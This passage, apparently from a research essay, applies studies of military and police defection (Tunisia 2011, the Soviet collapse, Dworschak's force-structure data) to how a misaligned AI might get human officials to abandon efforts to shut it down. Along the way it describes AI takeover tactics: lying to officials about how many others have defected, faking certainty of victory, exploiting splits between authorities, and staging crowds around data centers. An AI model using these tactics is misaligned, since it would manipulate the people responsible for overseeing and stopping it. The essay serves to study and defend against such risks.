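If the fourth official knew this, he would see no treatment gap and would have no reason to follow. The cascade would stop at three, but three might be all the AI needed. A limited number of places could also make officials start defecting sooner. In Kuran's model, officials wait for others to go first, but officials competing for three rewards would hurry, like depositors trying to withdraw their money before a failing bank runs out. The AI could exploit this by telling each official that only one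 other person had accepted.

Early defectors might not be safe either. Kuran observes that revolutionary governments later repress some of the people who risked their lives for the revolution. He suggests that their leaders remember how quickly support for the old government collapsed and fear the same could happen to them. While an AI still depended on human officials, it would have a similar reason to distrust people who had just changed sides.

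### The police mutiny in Tunisia

The flight of Tunisia's president, Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, on 14 January 2011 shows how quickly officers can follow one another in defecting. The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *When Militaries Turn Against Authoritarians* (2025) describes research by the sociologist Jean-Baptiste Gallopin, who reconstructed that day hour by hour from interviews, media reports and a leaked 1,200-page judicial investigation.

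In Tunisia, the leader of an elite force protecting the Interior Ministry started the mutiny. He sent the heads of similar units messages that were sometimes emphatic and sometimes cryptic or misleading. The commanders made their decisions one after another, and the president lost his protection and left the country with his family. The forty-endgames survey counts Tunisia as a case of the army shifting its loyalty, but the mutiny started among the police.

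Gallopin divides such events into three steps:

1. Large, persistent protests make the fall of the government seem possible.
2. Officers look for clues about what their colleagues will do, and often have to rely on scraps of information that may be false.
3. Once demonstrators overwhelm the security forces and mass killing seems close, officers fall into line with one another, either for the ruler or against him.

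The officers wanted to avoid a massacre and a battle among themselves. Each also feared being the only one to make the wrong choice. Gallopin argues in *Fear, Violence, and Restraint* that officers' immediate situation mattered more than their prior interests and motives.

A similar process can save a government. When Chinese troops first moved against the Tiananmen Square protests in 1989, many were confused, avoided their duties or disobeyed. China's leader, Deng Xiaoping, then signaled clearly that he meant to crush the protests. The government brought in heavily indoctrinated troops from remote regions, so that everyone would expect the protesters to lose.

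The events of one afternoon in one country can't show how much old grievances matter in general. Those grievances may explain why so few Tunisian officers tried to save Ben Ali once they had an alternative. But Gallopin's account makes it hard to believe that grievances alone determined when the mutiny started or how fast it spread.

This finding probably transfers to an AI better than Singh's, because officials can follow one another without expecting the challenger to reward them. In a group deciding whether to shut down a system that banks and hospitals rely on, nobody wants to be alone in ordering a disastrous shutdown or refusing a necessary one. If the most respected person in the group hesitates, the others may too, which would help the AI even if all of them want to stop it. If that person acts at once, the others may quickly follow.

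### Rival units and specialized units

Officials also defect because of how their own side organizes and treats them. Dworschak (2020), in *Jumping on the Bandwagon*, distinguishes two reasons for dividing a country's security forces:

- *Counterbalancing* creates rival forces that can fight one another if one of them attempts a coup. Rulers who do this often promote officers for loyalty and discourage joint training, which makes the forces less capable and frustrates the people in them.
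- *Differentiation* creates forces that specialize in different tasks. India, for example, prepares some units for conventional war with Pakistan and others for fighting insurgents at home.

Dworschak expected rival units to increase defection and specialized units to reduce it. Soldiers don't want to fight for a losing side, so they are more likely to stay if they have the training and equipment to win.

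He tested this on 144 violent and nonviolent campaigns in 91 countries between 1981 and 2006. He divided them into 928 campaign-years and recorded whether any part of the army, paramilitaries or police openly joined the opposition in each. His measure of specialization is

2√j + Σs²,

where j is the number of ground forces and s is each one's share of all personnel. A country with one force scores 3. Two equal forces give a score of about 3.33, while forces with 90 and 10 percent of the personnel give about 3.65. Unequal forces score higher because a small one could not do much to stop a coup by a large one, so it probably exists for some other purpose.

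The score alone doesn't show which of the two purposes applies, so Dworschak combined it with each country's underlying coup risk. Where that risk was lowest, the predicted probability of defection fell from 76 percent at a score of 3 to 14 percent at a score of 5. His model gives a 98 percent probability that dividing the forces reduces defection in these countries, and an 83 percent probability that it increases defection where coup risk was highest.

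The direction of these results is more convincing than their size. Defections occurred in about 22 percent of campaign-years, and the fall from 76 to 14 percent applies to countries at one extreme of the coup-risk scale. Dworschak's coefficients imply that each one-point increase on the index cuts the odds of defection by more than three quarters in those countries, but by about half in a country with the median coup risk. All the scores of 7 or more come from India, and the result weakens slightly when India is excluded. Dworschak also acknowledges that controlling for differences between countries is a weak way of establishing cause, and that the sizes of forces are an imperfect guide to what they are trained to do.

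Tunisia illustrates Dworschak's argument. Under President Habib Bourguiba, a well-funded army resented having to put down riots in 1978 and 1984 but did so without insubordination. Ben Ali kept his army small and poorly equipped, and Dworschak attributes the defections of 2011 to units that were unprepared for mass protest. This is compatible with Gallopin's account, since officers who don't know how to handle a situation may pay more attention to what their colleagues do.

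Incumbents create rival units themselves, so the damage these units do should still occur when the challenger is an AI. A government that set its agencies to spy on one another might learn of a crisis too late because the agencies would be reluctant to share information. A company that promoted managers for their loyalty to its founder could end up with people who didn't know how to respond to a crisis.

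Specialized units should also help. A team that had practiced disconnecting data centers and running hospitals without AI would have less reason to give up than one that had never tried, provided the training gave it a real chance of success. If an AI could defeat any human team, the specialists might be the first to realize it, and their expertise would make them more pessimistic than other people.

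Some precautions against disloyalty resemble counterbalancing but can avoid its drawbacks. For example, teams that share control of an AI's off-switch need not be rivals, as long as they train together and each understands why the others exist. Dworschak's findings are a reason not to make people less competent in order to make them easier to control.

### The Soviet collapse

Anisin (2022), in *Military Defection During the Collapse of the Soviet Union*, looked for defections in all 15 Soviet republics. He counted people who failed to report for duty as well as those who disobeyed orders. Subordinates defected in 13 republics and commanders in three: Estonia, Ukraine and Russia. He found no defections in Kazakhstan or Kyrgyzstan.

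He identified four pathways to defection, and several republics experienced more than one:

- *Resistance and repression*: soldiers refused to act against crowds, or left after having done so. His table lists this pathway in four republics, though his conclusion says three.
- *A coup*: commanders turned against the government in Moscow in August 1991.
- *Hazing*: conscripts avoided an army in which other soldiers beat, robbed and sexually abused them. This affected 13 republics.
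- *Territorial disintegration*: people in 12 republics refused to serve the Soviet Union because they wanted to serve a new national government or political movement.

General Dzhokhar Dudayev, one of the commanders, led an air division at Tartu in Estonia and sympathized with Estonian independence. He refused to shut down Estonian media and later announced that he would not let Soviet troops pass through the republic's airspace.

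Draft compliance varied widely across the Soviet republics. Between 1989 and 1990, the share of conscripts who reported for duty fell from 100 to 22.5 percent in Armenia and from 94 to 18.5 percent in Georgia. In Russia, it fell only from 100 to 95.4 percent, and in Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan it stayed at 100 percent.

The independence movements fit this pattern better than hazing does, because hazing was common throughout the armed forces. Anisin cites an estimate that hazing led as many as 60 to 70 percent of conscripts from non-Slavic republics to refuse service in the late 1980s. That is hard to reconcile with the draft figures for 1990, when 93 percent still reported in Tajikistan and 96.1 percent in Turkmenistan. Hazing may have mattered most where a national movement also encouraged young men to stay away.

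Anisin's work also shows how much larger studies can leave out. NAVCO 2.0, the dataset Dworschak used for his record of defections, covers seven of the 15 republics and lists a defection in only two of them. Part of the difference comes from Dworschak's definition, which counts only people who openly joined the opposition and so excludes conscripts who hid from the draft. People who quietly stop serving could be important in an AI crisis, but many studies of defection would not count them.

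Mistreatment can drive people away whatever the challenger is like. The Soviet conscripts avoided the army because of how it treated them, and they didn't need an offer from anyone else. If an AI company or government agency overworked its security staff or ignored their warnings, some might resign or stop reporting problems. Most employees can leave much more easily than a Soviet conscript could. Even those who hate the idea of an AI taking power might quit, and fewer people would then be able to stop it.

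Territorial disintegration is different because people who defect need another authority to serve. Dudayev sympathized with an Estonian movement, and conscripts in Lithuania and Georgia had new national institutions that claimed their service. A misaligned AI would not directly provide such an authority, but it could benefit from a dispute among humans. If a national government ordered a data center to close and a regional government ordered it to stay open, guards who obeyed the region might think they were being loyal. A coup during an AI crisis could have a similar effect, since the plotters might want power for themselves and give little thought to the AI.

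### When there is no crowd

Many accounts of defection describe soldiers refusing to attack crowds. In April 1989, Soviet troops broke up a demonstration in Tbilisi, the Georgian capital, and 19 people died. Gorbachev refused to accept responsibility for the order, the public blamed the army, and the armed forces became more hesitant to intervene in domestic unrest. In August 1991, crowds surrounded the parliament building in Moscow, and soldiers did not carry out orders to use force. Anisin mentions that the mostly Russian officers were unwilling to attack other Russians in the center of their own capital.

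Officials might be able to cut off an AI's electricity or network access without confronting a crowd. If so, research on when soldiers refuse to fire would be of little use in predicting whether these officials would obey.

Without a crowd, officials would also lack a shared signal. In Gallopin's sequence, officers start to doubt the government's future because they can all see protesters filling the streets. Most officials might not see an AI's progress inside computer networks, so there might be no moment when they all start wondering about one another. A failed shutdown, the sudden resignation of a well-known official, or a false report that the AI had spread might have the same effect as a protest.

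If an AI's supporters surrounded a data center, the findings about restraint would apply again, so the AI would have a reason to organize such a crowd and keep it peaceful. But a crowd could also demand that a government shut down a dangerous system that the government wanted to keep. Soldiers who refused to disperse these protesters would be disobeying the government without helping the AI, so their refusal would not count as defection in the sense used here.

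### The findings compared

The verdicts below are judgments. "Applies in part" means that only some of the mechanism carries over, or that it applies only under certain conditions, such as before automation ends the AI's need for people.

| Finding | Assumption it needs | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuran's thresholds | Officials hide their views and watch one another | Applies in part | Hidden pessimism could spread suddenly, but joining the AI might bring no benefit |
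| Singh on making success look certain | The winner treats its supporters better | Applies in part | An AI could fake certainty, but without a treatment gap it would mostly cause people to leave |
| Safety in numbers | The incumbent can't punish everyone, and the challenger accepts latecomers | Applies in part | Punishment still becomes harder, but late defectors may be worthless to an AI |
| Gallopin on the Tunisian mutiny | Officers fear acting differently from their colleagues | Applies | They can copy one another's hesitation without any reward |
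| Dworschak on rival units | Distrust and poor training weaken a force | Applies | The incumbent causes the damage |
| Dworschak on specialized units | Training gives people a real chance of winning | Applies in part | It would not help against an AI that no team could stop |
| Anisin on hazing | Mistreated people can leave or refuse to serve | Applies | They need no offer from a challenger |
| Anisin on territorial disintegration | Another authority claims people's loyalty | Applies in part | An AI would need a dispute between human authorities |
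| Refusal to repress crowds | Obeying means hurting civilians | Fails | Stopping an AI may involve no crowd, though the finding returns if one gathers |
| Albrecht and Ohl on rank and monitoring | Superiors can watch and punish subordinates | Applies | This depends on the incumbent's own hierarchy |
| Eschenauer-Engler on material benefits | Officials' benefits depend on the incumbent's survival | Applies | An AI victory could end the same benefits |
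| Ethnic stacking | The challenger is hostile to one human group | Applies in part | It matters if the AI works through a human faction |
| Robinson on collaboration | The challenger needs local help to rule | Applies in part | The need ends once machines can do the work |
| Paine on radical challengers | Officials know that the challenger threatens all of them | Applies in part | An AI could hide the threat until it had won |
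| Geddes on returning to the barracks | The army survives the change of ruler | Fails | An AI with its own machines would have no need for a human army |
| Selectorate theory | The winner needs a coalition | Fails | An AI that could govern with machines would need no coalition |
| Myerson's court | Supporters can remove a ruler who cheats them | Fails | Human supporters would probably lose this power after an AI victory |
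| The Benin and Togo comparison | The army can enforce promises made to it | Fails | Soldiers could not enforce a promise against machines able to defeat them |
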